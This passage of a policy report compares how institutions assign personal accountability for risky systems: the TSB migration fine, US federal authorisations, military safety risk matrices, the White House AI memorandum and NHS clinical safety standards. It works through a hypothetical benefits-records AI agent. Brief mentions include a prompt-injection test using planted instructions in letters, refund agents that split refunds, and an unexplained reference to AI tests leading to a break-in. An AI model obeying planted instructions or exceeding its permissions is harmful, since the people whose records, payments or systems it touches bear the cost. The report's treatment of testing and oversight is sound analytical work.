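The PRA set Abarca's fine at 15 per cent of his income in the year before the migration, when he earned about £777,000. That came to £116,600, which a 30 per cent discount for settling early reduced to £81,620. Because he settled, no tribunal examined the PRA's findings.

TSB had settled with both regulators in December 2022. It paid £29.75 million to the FCA and £18.9 million to the PRA, reduced from £42.5 million and £27 million. Together, the bank's fines were almost 600 times the size of Abarca's, but his was the only one of the three that directly cost an individual money.

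### Scapegoats and defensive paperwork

Naming one person can help everyone else avoid blame. A critic could argue that Abarca was a scapegoat, fined personally for a collective failure. Sabadell had publicly committed TSB to a date, and the directors approved the migration with four of the twelve executives' statements still missing. The PRA criticised the board for failing to challenge the executives about several of the problems.

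It is hard to call the technology chief a scapegoat, though, because he had designed the programme, managed the supplier and helped to postpone the move once before. He had far more influence over the outcome than the operator convicted after the Tempe crash had over the design of the test car. It is fairer to criticise the regulators for pursuing him but not the directors, who had their own decisions to explain.

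The worry that a written warning, like a signed approval, can become evidence against its author is harder to dismiss. American security chiefs had this fear after October 2023, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown. Hackers had broken into the company's Orion software in 2020. Tannenbaum and Rudawski's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) recounts that the SEC alleged fraud and poor internal controls, largely based on SolarWinds' public statements about its security. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) describes the lawsuit as the SEC's first formal action against a chief information security officer. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that the SEC would turn honest internal assessments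 into weapons and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses.

A judge threw out part of the case in 2024, and the two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case instead, and it cannot bring the same claims again. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the parties did not explain what had changed. The SEC's release, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says only that the agency was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The dismissal ended the case against Brown but did not settle whether other security chiefs could face similar claims.

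The two cases give managers different incentives about putting doubts in writing. The SEC accused SolarWinds of telling investors a better story than the facts supported, and a frank internal memo helps to prove that kind of accusation. Abarca was accused by the PRA of failing to inquire, so a frank memo would have helped his defence by showing that he had looked. If he had written to the board that SABIS's letter was a forecast he had not yet verified, the PRA would have found it much harder to fine him. A regulator that wants candid records should probably punish managers for failing to inquire and count written doubts in their favour.

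TSB also shows that a board can receive extensive documentation and still not be properly informed. The directors had 972 pages of papers, which did not include the supplier's caveats. Some of the reviews by TSB's risk and audit teams were narrow in scope or out of date by April, and the PRA found no sign that anyone had specifically told the board about those limits.

### Whether personal accountability changes conduct

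The PRA's evaluation supports the regime, but less strongly than its figures suggest. In its surveys, 94 per cent of senior managers said the regime had brought positive changes in behaviour, and about 95 per cent of firms reported a positive effect. However, the managers were describing their own industry's behaviour to the body that approves their appointments and can fine them, and the PRA could not compare them with similar managers outside the regime. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions involved. That criticism is weaker, since even a small sample can be informative if respondents have no reason to flatter the questioner.

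The PRA also reported less favourable results. It could not tell whether the regime had led banks to cut executives' pay more often after failures, and firms were making only limited use of the formal notices for reporting misconduct. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) concluded that "irresolute application" was holding the regime back. According to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*, the fine on Abarca was the PRA's first action for a breach of the senior managers' conduct rules, seven years after they took effect. The PRA says it relies mainly on supervision rather than punishment, so a count of fines understates what it does, but a manager in 2018 had little reason to think a penalty was likely.

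Experiments test cause and effect more cleanly than surveys do. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research on how people's judgement changes when they know they will have to justify it. Accountability reduced some biases and amplified others, according to Hall's (2015) summary. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability makes people think more self-critically when they expect, before deciding, to answer to an audience they respect whose views they don't know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can save effort by saying it.

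Abarca's position met few of these conditions. He knew that Sabadell wanted TSB on its platform and had announced a date. He had also co-written the February 2016 memo arguing for that platform, so admitting doubts later would have meant questioning his own advice. Most of the experiments involved much smaller decisions than moving a bank, and nobody can know how he would have acted under a different arrangement. Still, the experiments suggest that TSB would have gained more from having a sceptic with no stake in the migration question him before he signed than from requiring another signature.

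There is therefore much stronger evidence that assigned duties help a regulator find the accountable person than that they make that person more careful. TSB had the regime in place for two years before the migration, with Abarca named as responsible for the risk, and still went live too early.

### What the regime requires for AI in 2026

Britain has no financial rules written specifically for AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, so the FCA and PRA apply their existing ones, including the Senior Managers Regime. The PRA decided in 2020 to fit new risks into existing management roles where it could. Responsibility for a bank's AI system might therefore fall to the technology chief, the head of the business that uses it, or the manager in charge of outsourcing, and the bank has to decide which.

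Three-quarters of British financial firms use AI, according to RPC's *AI in financial services*. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published a report arguing that regulators were doing too little about the risks. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) lists the report's recommendations, including that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported that the committee wanted the FCA to spell out how far senior managers should be expected to understand the AI their firms use.

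Parliament published the regulators' replies in April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to its work with firms, including a service where they can experiment with AI, and to its 2024 AI Update, which sets out how the Senior Managers Regime and the duty to consumers already apply. That settles whether the regime covers AI, but the committee had asked how much assurance is enough, which is a harder question. The Treasury, meanwhile, has been looking for ways to make the regime less burdensome, and consulted on them in *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025).

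RPC reports a concern that senior managers may be unable to show that they understand and control a system whose decisions nobody can fully explain. The TSB case makes this look somewhat less daunting. The PRA faulted Abarca for not asking whether the tests were finished, who had checked the subcontractors' answers and whether earlier faults had changed the situation. It did not fault him for failing to understand how the data centres divided their traffic. A manager who cannot explain any of an AI model's outputs can still ask the supplier similar questions, such as whether it tested the version the bank will use, whether anyone has tested that version with the bank's own data and permissions, and what went wrong in the trial.

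The case is less useful as a guide to what managers should do after approving a system. Abarca signed off on one launch of SABIS's platform, on a weekend known in advance. A supplier may update an AI model every few months, and a manager who checked the first version thoroughly would need guidance from the FCA on when to check again.

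## US federal authorisations and the signed acceptance of risk

When a US federal official approves a government computer system, the approval normally has an expiry date and a list of events that will reopen it. The official remains accountable for the system while it runs, whereas TSB's technology chief signed for a single weekend in April 2018. The federal approval covers security and privacy. The US military has a separate method for deciding who may accept the risk of an accident, and in April 2025 the White House added a signature requirement specifically for AI.

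### Authorisation to operate

An authorisation to operate is a senior official's written decision to accept the security and privacy risk of running a system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the federal government, sets out the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, December 2018). A related rule, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires an agency to assign each system a senior authorising official, who must approve the system before it starts operating.

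The authorising official decides on the basis of a package of documents:

- an executive summary of the main risks
- security and privacy plans, which describe the protections, or "controls", that the system has or will have
- assessment reports, in which an assessor records whether those controls work
- a plan of action and milestones for correcting the weaknesses

If the system's owner repairs a control, the assessor tests it again and adds the new result but leaves the original finding in place, so an investigator can see years later what the assessor first found. The official also receives the assessment reports themselves, whereas TSB's directors never saw their supplier's letter. A package can still be as hard to absorb as TSB's 972 pages, and a busy official may read only the summary.

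The decision document states whether the system may run, on what conditions, until when, and which events will prompt a review. Conditions can limit the number of users, the hours of use or the functions switched on. An official can also authorise a short live test before all the controls are in place, with extra logging and monitoring. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, all activity stops. The official can withdraw an authorisation, for instance if the owner lets the monitoring lapse.

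A representative may analyse the risk and work out a response on the official's behalf, but acceptance of the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization". NIST's *RMF Authorize Step* (2016) describes the purpose of the step as accountability through a senior official's decision. Delegation would defeat that purpose, because the person signing would tend to be a project manager whose superiors had already promised a launch date. The rule doesn't ensure that the official understands the system, though, and most officials will depend on what their staff tell them.

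Several officials may authorise a system jointly. They are then collectively accountable, and the authorisation lasts only while they all agree. Each of them can therefore veto the whole system, which makes joint authorisation safer than the division of labour that Minard and Mellendorf propose.

An agency that wants to adopt a system another agency has already authorised can issue an authorisation to use. One of its own officials reviews the existing package, considers how old the results are and how the new setting differs, and accepts the risk to the agency's own information. The adopting agency remains responsible for that risk despite the first agency's approval. The retailer with the refund agent could have applied a similar rule to its supplier's model.

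Many authorisations expire on a set date. An agency with good continuous monitoring can drop the date, but the authorising official must still review the risk at regular intervals. Events such as a new threat, a significant change to the system or a change of authorising official can reopen the decision sooner. A new official who finds the risk acceptable signs a new document and formally takes over responsibility for it.

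NIST leaves agencies to define a "significant change" and expects them to handle most changes through monitoring. This could be a problem for AI because a supplier's new model may behave differently even if no controls change. Agencies therefore have to list model updates in advance as a trigger for reauthorisation.

The authorisation package also focuses mainly on whether the controls work. An agent with valid credentials could edit the wrong person's record without breaching any of them.

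### How MIL-STD-882E decides who signs

Safety engineers instead start from the harm a system could cause. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's safety standard since 2012, they list the system's hazards and assess how severe and how likely an accident from each would be. Each combination of severity and probability has a code, and a matrix assigns each code one of four risk levels, according to slides published by NDIA (2014), a defence industry association.

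| Probability over the life of an item | Catastrophic: death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or a loss of $1–10 million | Marginal: injury costing a day's work, or a loss of $100,000–$1 million | Negligible: lesser injury, or a smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
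| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The severity categories also cover environmental damage and some further injuries. The numbers for probability are examples from an appendix, and the standard's main definitions are in words, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". A sixth probability level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Engineers cannot use it merely because they have trained the operators or put up a warning.

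The higher the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. The defence department's acquisition rules have long let only the top acquisition executive of the Army, Navy or Air Force accept high risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept serious risks, and a programme's manager can accept medium and low ones. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. If accidents or users' reports later show that the risk differs from the estimate, someone must accept the revised risk.

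This arrangement leaves the decision to someone who can refuse, but it gives programme managers a reason to keep their estimates low. A medium risk needs only the manager's own signature, while a serious one means a delay, a meeting with a superior and perhaps a refusal. Severity is hard to argue down when a failure would plainly kill someone, but probability is often a matter of judgement. A critical hazard is a serious risk at a probability of 1 in 900 and a medium risk at 1 in 1,100. Few engineers could defend a distinction that fine, and a manager could honestly prefer the lower estimate.

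### Software and unknown failure rates

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick by counting how often similar valves have stuck. They have no such history for a new program, which will fail every time it meets a situation that its programmers handled incorrectly. MIL-STD-882E therefore does not let them assess software by severity and probability alone. For a hazard of a given severity, the amount of control the software has determines how thoroughly they must examine it.

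| How much control the software has | Required work | Risk if the work is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts and nothing can step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing | High |
| Semi-autonomous: it acts, but an independent safeguard has time to step in | The same, without the code | Serious |
| Redundant: something or someone else must complete its commands | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing | Medium |
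| Influential: it informs operators, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | Safety testing | Low |

A fifth category covers software with no effect on safety. The last column contains the standard's best idea for anyone working with AI, which is that a team that has not done the work cannot record a low risk just because nothing has gone wrong so far. The programme manager must either pay for the work or get someone senior enough to accept the higher risk.

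AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* lists AI and autonomy among the hazards that programmes must assess in this way. But a team can do all the required work on an AI model and still learn little about it. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that engineers normally check software against a specification, whereas a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data and has no explicit specification to check it against. Engineers can read a neural network's code to see how it combines numbers, but they can't tell from the code how it will handle an unusual letter from a pensioner.

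Kroll and Berzins argue that a model will do worse in real use than in testing, because a finite test set cannot cover every situation that arises in use. They also doubt the usual remedy of human supervision, because supervisors are prone to the complacency seen in Tempe and lose skills through lack of practice.

They are more hopeful about limits. If engineers can show that everything the model could do within certain limits is safe, they need not predict which of those things it will do. The assumptions behind the limits may stop being true, so those need checking too. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), makes a related proposal to replace probability in the military's matrix with a measure of how effective the safeguards are. Engineers can often test a safeguard even when they don't know how often they will need it.

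### The White House memorandum on high-impact AI

Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to adopt AI faster but also to take minimum precautions with "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Some uses are presumed to qualify, including decisions about who gets or keeps a government benefit. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

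Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. If a supplier will not reveal the model's workings, the agency can query the model and study its answers. The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person accepting the risk, who must sign. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and consider feedback. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, appeal.

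Under the rule on comments, a signatory who overrules the reviewer cannot easily claim they didn't know about the objection. But the reviewer has no veto, and the memorandum does not require the signatory to answer the comments.

The memorandum differs from the military standard on who should sign. Agencies must let officials accept AI risks "at the lowest appropriate level", and the memorandum encourages them to choose whoever is accountable for the result the AI is meant to achieve. That person understands the work and will suffer if the AI fails. But they may also have a target to meet, and the memorandum does not require a more senior official to sign for a riskier system.

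The chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system, but must find in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer may not delegate this power, and must renew each waiver annually and report it to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must publish summaries as far as the law and government policy allow. Small, short pilots are exempt from the practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. One possible objection is that the officer who decides on exceptions is also responsible for promoting the use of AI.

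A federal AI system still needs an authorisation to operate, which is separate from the acceptance of AI risk. An agent may therefore have two signatories, one for its security and one for its effects on the public, and each could reasonably assume that the other had considered what happens when a secure agent makes a mistake with its own valid credentials. An agency could avoid this by having one person sign both documents, which neither NIST's framework nor the memorandum appears to forbid. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) also advises organisations to use their existing software processes for AI wherever possible.

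### Compliance in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use and had withdrawn or postponed four others. NASA said that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update and did not reply.

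Some agencies complied by reclassifying systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory. They may well have been right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the change removed the duty to test and review the systems, just as rating a risk as less probable removes the need for a senior official's signature. FedScoop had already found from agencies' 2025 compliance plans that some were more thorough than others in deciding what counted as high-impact.

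The memorandum presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office gave narrower advice in August 2026. The office said that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category. The two positions are compatible if a human really makes the decision and the AI only helps. They conflict if a recruiter with 800 applications reads only the 20 that the AI ranks highest, because the AI has then rejected the other 780.

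Waivers were rare in April. The Department of Energy had one, which removed the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department did not class as high-impact. Since September, a directive at the Department of Homeland Security has let its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so the White House memorandum's conditions should still apply to high-impact AI, but they may not restrict waivers of departmental bans that go further than the memorandum.

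### A record for an agent that alters benefit records

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants an AI agent to read scanned letters and update people's records overnight. The payment system recalculates benefits the next morning. One hazard is that the agent enters one person's income on another's record and so stops a payment that should have continued.

The payment system applies fixed rules to whatever the agent has entered, so the agent's output is the principal basis for stopping the payment. The programme manager would therefore have only a weak argument that the agent is not high-impact because it only updates records and the payment system makes the decision.

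None of the federal documents has fields for everything an investigator would want, and neither does the safety case in English hospitals or the EU's declaration of conformity. The record below combines the authorisation to operate with the memorandum's impact assessment. It also includes the military's risk matrix, which a civilian agency isn't required to use.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Records agent 3.2, with the supplier's model fixed at its December 2026 version; instructions and permissions attached |
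| Permitted use | Update addresses, household members and income from scanned letters. No changes to bank details and no recording of deaths |
| Safety review: findings | In 2,000 simulated nights built from past letters, the agent never stopped payments wrongly on a large scale |
| Safety review: limits | Every test letter was clean and correctly separated from the next. Nobody tested whether caseworkers would notice errors |
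| Security review: findings | Instructions planted in 400 letters had no effect. The agent's credentials cannot reach bank details |
| Security review: limits | Reviewers could not inspect the supplier's model and did not examine the scanning contractor |
| Dissent | The independent reviewer wants the payment system to hold any night's changes that would stop more than 100 payments. The signatory declines, because this would delay the launch by four months |
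| Residual risk | The agent may put income on the wrong records and stop more than $1 million in payments. Severity critical, probability unknown and treated as frequent, risk high |
| Signatory | The agency's deputy head, by name, who may refuse or stop the launch. Two named engineers may switch the agent off at any hour |
| Date and expiry | Signed 11 January 2027; expires 11 July 2027 |
| Triggers for re-approval | A new model version, a new type of record, a new scanning contractor, 50 wrongly stopped payments in a month, or a new signatory |

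The entries on limits are probably the most useful, and they are the easiest to leave out. The statement "passed safety review" would be true of this agent, but it would omit the fact that every test letter was clean. The permitted use matters because agencies now have orders to share their AI. Bowman warns that another office may use a model for a purpose the original review did not cover.

Unlike the memorandum, the field for dissent requires the signatory to reply. The deputy head may have a good reason for declining, such as a backlog that is already leaving people unpaid, but any reason now goes on record with a date.

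### How one estimate changes the signatory

In the first draft, the programme manager rated the risk as medium. The team had guessed that a failure on this scale had an 8 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, and that caseworkers checking the changes each morning would catch nine in ten such failures. This left a 0.8 in 1,000 chance of an uncaught failure, which counts as remote. A critical hazard of remote probability is a medium risk, so the programme manager could have signed the acceptance alone.

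| Basis for the estimate | Chance in a year | Probability level | Risk | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's guess; caseworkers catch 9 in 10 | 0.08% | Remote | Medium | Programme manager |
| Team's guess; caseworkers catch 8 in 10 | 0.16% | Occasional | Serious | Head of the benefits division |
| The most that the 2,000 clean tests leave open | 31% | Frequent | High | Deputy head of the agency |

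Nobody had measured how many failures the caseworkers would catch, yet whether the manager needs a superior's signature depends on whether the assumed rate is nine in ten or eight in ten. Staff cuts may also mean the caseworkers are not there to catch any. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after such cuts.

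The last row uses only the test results. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 2,000 simulated nights, that is 0.0015 a night. Over 250 working nights a year, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^250, or about 31 per cent. The true figure may be far lower, but the agency cannot establish that from these tests. To justify "remote" by testing alone, it would need about 750,000 simulated nights without a failure, or 3,000 years of work, and the test letters would have to resemble the real ones.

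The military's method for software gives a similar result without any arithmetic. If the caseworkers' check is too weak to count as a safeguard, the agent counts as autonomous, and because nobody can usefully analyse the model's code, the risk is high. Here too, a manager can lower the assessed risk by saying that the caseworkers must complete the agent's commands when they only glance at a sample.

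Reducing the severity is a more honest way to lower the risk. If an average payment is $800, the hold that the reviewer wanted would limit the loss to $80,000 a night. As long as someone noticed within a day, the severity would be negligible and the risk medium, even if failures were frequent. Engineers could also test the hold like ordinary software. The programme manager could then sign without guessing how the model behaves.

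However, the dollar thresholds are a poor measure of harm to people on benefits. A loss of $800 is negligible on the military's scale but may cause a tenant to lose their home. MIL-STD-882E allows other definitions if the department formally approves them, and a benefits agency should probably count the households harmed as well as the money lost.

### If both reviews missed the hazard

Suppose that in March 2027 the scanning contractor installs new software, which splits long letters in the wrong place. The agent reads each stray second page as part of the next person's letter. In one night it stops 6,000 payments, worth $4.8 million. The safety reviewers tested only correctly separated letters, and the security reviewers looked for attackers. No trigger applies, because the contractor hasn't changed. NIST warns that changes made by outside providers can be hard to detect.

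The agency could use the record to establish who accepted the risk and to check whether the version running that night was the approved one. The record would also show that the deputy head knew about both gaps in the testing. Nobody had predicted that the scanner would split letters wrongly, but the recorded residual risk included the harm that resulted, with income on the wrong records and large sums unpaid. Under Dennis Thompson's test, the deputy head could not claim ignorance of the danger, only of how it would come about.

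The entry on dissent would matter most, because it would show that the signatory overruled the independent reviewer on the hold. Both reviews missed the scanning fault, and the independent reviewer had not foreseen it either, but the hold would have stopped its effects at 100 payments, whatever the cause. Without the record, the agency could truthfully describe the incident as a fault that nobody foresaw.

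The record could not show whether the reviewers had been careless. To judge that, an investigator would need the test files and other experts' opinions on whether a competent reviewer would have tried badly scanned letters. The record also could not prove that the deputy head understood how much assurance 2,000 clean tests gave. If the entries on limits had been blank, the record would have shown an official relying on two favourable reports with no reason to doubt them, which would have helped the deputy head and hurt the reviewers.

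The 6,000 people without their money would need the human review and appeal that the memorandum calls for. Knowing who signed would not help them. In April 2026, FedScoop found that the State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of the department's two remaining high-impact systems.

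## Safety sign-offs for software in English hospitals

National Health Service (NHS) standards call for two written safety assessments before a hospital in England uses clinical software, one by the manufacturer and one by the hospital. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, asked NHS organisations how many of their systems had both. About 17 per cent of the systems had both, and about 70 per cent had neither.

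The standards date from 2009 and cover ordinary software as well as AI. English hospitals have had many years to get used to producing these records, while US agencies had one year to prepare for the White House's AI rules.

### The two standards

The manufacturer follows the standard DCB0129, and the hospital follows DCB0160. DCB stands for Data Coordination Board, which published both. Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A patient says, "If I'd had chest pain, I would have called an ambulance," and the scribe records that the patient had chest pain. The manufacturer can measure how often its tool makes this mistake, and might rely on clinicians to check each draft. But only the hospital knows that its clinicians have two minutes between patients to do that. So the manufacturer can give every customer the same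 assessment, but each hospital has to write its own.

Both sides keep a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient. The hospital's entry for the scribe might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The scribe records a hypothetical remark as a fact |
| Possible harm | Another doctor relies on the note and gives the wrong treatment |
| Manufacturer's controls | Tests on conditional sentences; no draft enters the record until a clinician approves it |
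| Hospital's controls | Training, and a monthly comparison of 50 notes with their transcripts |
| Residual risk | Clinicians may approve drafts without reading them closely |

The log supports the system's safety case, and a safety case report summarises the argument. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this approach with assuming that a product is safe if it meets technical standards. A certificate for the scribe would count as evidence, but the hospital would still have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable in its own clinics.

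Each side must also appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer runs or oversees the assessment, and the work can include judging the evidence that the organisation has reduced or accepted each risk.

The safety standards for software in English hospitals give overall accountability to "top management", so the hospital's leaders answer for the residual risk. But "top management" is a group, so each hospital still needs to decide which of its leaders can refuse an AI scribe.

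### How binding the standards are

NHS England, which runs the health service, describes compliance with the standards as mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and Oskrochi and colleagues call it a legal requirement. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains more precisely that health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This duty generally means that an organisation must consider the standard properly and have a good reason if it departs from it. A hospital that never considered the standard could not claim to have had such a reason.

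Parliament has since made stronger duties possible. The wording of the law changed from "have regard to" to "must comply" on 7 July 2025, and since 5 February 2026 the law has allowed the same duty to extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, but the 2018 versions still carry the weaker duty. It consulted the public on the revision from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

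Enforcement may matter more than the wording of the standards. Each hospital is responsible for checking its own compliance, and nobody monitors it centrally. NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers in 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and they consistently called the existing means of enforcement insufficient.

### Clinical safety and security in one form

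A hospital buying software should also ask the manufacturer for a completed Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) form. The form covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. The hospital should record the product, the version number and the results, and repeat the relevant parts after an upgrade.

NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* puts a safety review and a security review in one form but suggests a different accountable officer for each. For clinical safety, it suggests a senior clinician, such as the chief clinical information officer, and for technical security, the chief information security officer or chief technology officer. The guidance does not suggest anyone to sign for the two together. It mentions "corporate risk owners" only where one organisation buys software on behalf of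 others.

An AI scribe can easily cause a problem that neither officer catches. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* cautions that users may unintentionally use a scribe outside its intended purpose. A doctor might ask it to tidy up a note and add anything missing, and it might add a diagnosis. The security officer would see an authorised user making an ordinary request, and the safety officer may have assessed the scribe only as a note-taker. The retailer's reviewers missed the split refunds in the same way. Having both assessments in one form helps only if somebody reads them together.

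In February 2026, NHS England issued a shorter form with a quarter fewer questions. Marsh (2026) reports in *DTAC V2* that a supplier can now skip most of the security section if it holds Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, and signs a cyber security charter. Marsh's firm follows the form closely and sells help with it. The earlier version asked suppliers for evidence of vulnerability and penetration testing, so some hospitals may now receive a certificate and a signed charter instead of test results. The change spares suppliers from answering the same questions twice, but a company's certificate is little evidence of how its AI scribe handles hostile instructions.

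### The 2025 count

In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests, which public bodies must normally answer, to 239 organisations: 187 hospital, mental health and community trusts, 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. By June, 204 (85 per cent) had replied. Of these, 178 reported how many systems they used, 14,747 in total. A product used by ten trusts counts ten times, which is reasonable because each trust needs its own assessment.

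| Safety case reports held | Share of systems | Systems with usable data |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and hospital's | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| Hospital's only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because not every organisation answered every question. The median organisation held both reports for 25.6 per cent of its systems. This is higher than the overall figure of 17.3 per cent because organisations with many systems tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations held both reports for every system they used, and sixteen did not hold both for any system. The fully compliant trust with the most systems had 50.

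The finding that more than 10,000 systems had no documented assurance attracted the most attention. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* quoted Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, calling the findings "alarming" but not surprising. The researchers counted 5,982 such systems and reached the larger figure by assuming that the organisations that gave no details were about as compliant as those that did. The organisations that gave no details may have been less compliant, since some had no central register of their software.

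The percentages also depend on what each organisation counted. One trust reported 1,115 systems, while others reported three. The original standards cover any product that provides electronic information for health and care, but later official guidance limits them to products that affect direct care in near real time. A careful trust that listed every minor system could therefore look worse than one that counted only its patient records and prescribing software. Some of the systems without reports may not have needed them under the narrower definition.

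A missing report also does not prove that nobody assessed the system. Oskrochi and colleagues sometimes say these systems never had a risk assessment, but their data show only that the organisation could not produce one. One respondent said that suppliers should provide DCB0129 documents by default but that "it is not recorded". The difference between a missing assessment and a missing record would be small for an investigator after an accident, because without a record it is unclear whether there was a review at all. In most other cases in this field, people can at least argue about whether reviewers missed a danger or managers overruled them.

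### Missing records and harm to patients

The study did not measure harm, so it cannot show that patients were worse off where a safety case was missing. The researchers did not know how complex each system was or how many patients it affected, and they did not assess the quality of the reports. They know of safety cases that organisations copied from elsewhere or never updated, so the 17 per cent with both reports includes some poor ones. The study left out general practice and social care.

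Many of the unassured systems are old. In 2024 the safety officers' council argued that the clinical risk was probably lower for software that had run without trouble for years. Oskrochi and colleagues respond with examples of faults that stayed hidden, including an error in one supplier's version of QRISK2, a calculator for the risk of heart disease, that lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The error is a good reason not to treat a lack of reported problems as proof of safety, particularly as staff often fail to report software problems. But it does not show that a safety case would have caught the error, or that unassured systems go wrong more often. To find out, researchers would have to compare incidents at similar hospitals with and without assessments, and look for faults themselves instead of relying on staff reports.

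Oskrochi and colleagues think an injured patient could cite the missing record as evidence that the hospital had been reckless. If courts agreed, managers would have less to gain by not signing.

### Who is in charge and what they have signed

BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes the researchers' follow-up study, published in August 2026, of who does the safety work. Organisations had, on average, the equivalent of one full-time clinical safety officer, and trusts had 1.3. An average trust reported 107 systems, or about 80 for each full-time officer. An officer who did nothing else would have fewer than three working days a year for each system, and comments from the organisations suggested that most officers also had other duties.

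Eleven organisations had made the safety officer's work part of a senior leader's job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. Senior leaders are harder to ignore, but the researchers point out that they have the least time for the work. The same leader might also review the evidence and then accept the risk, with nobody to question either decision.

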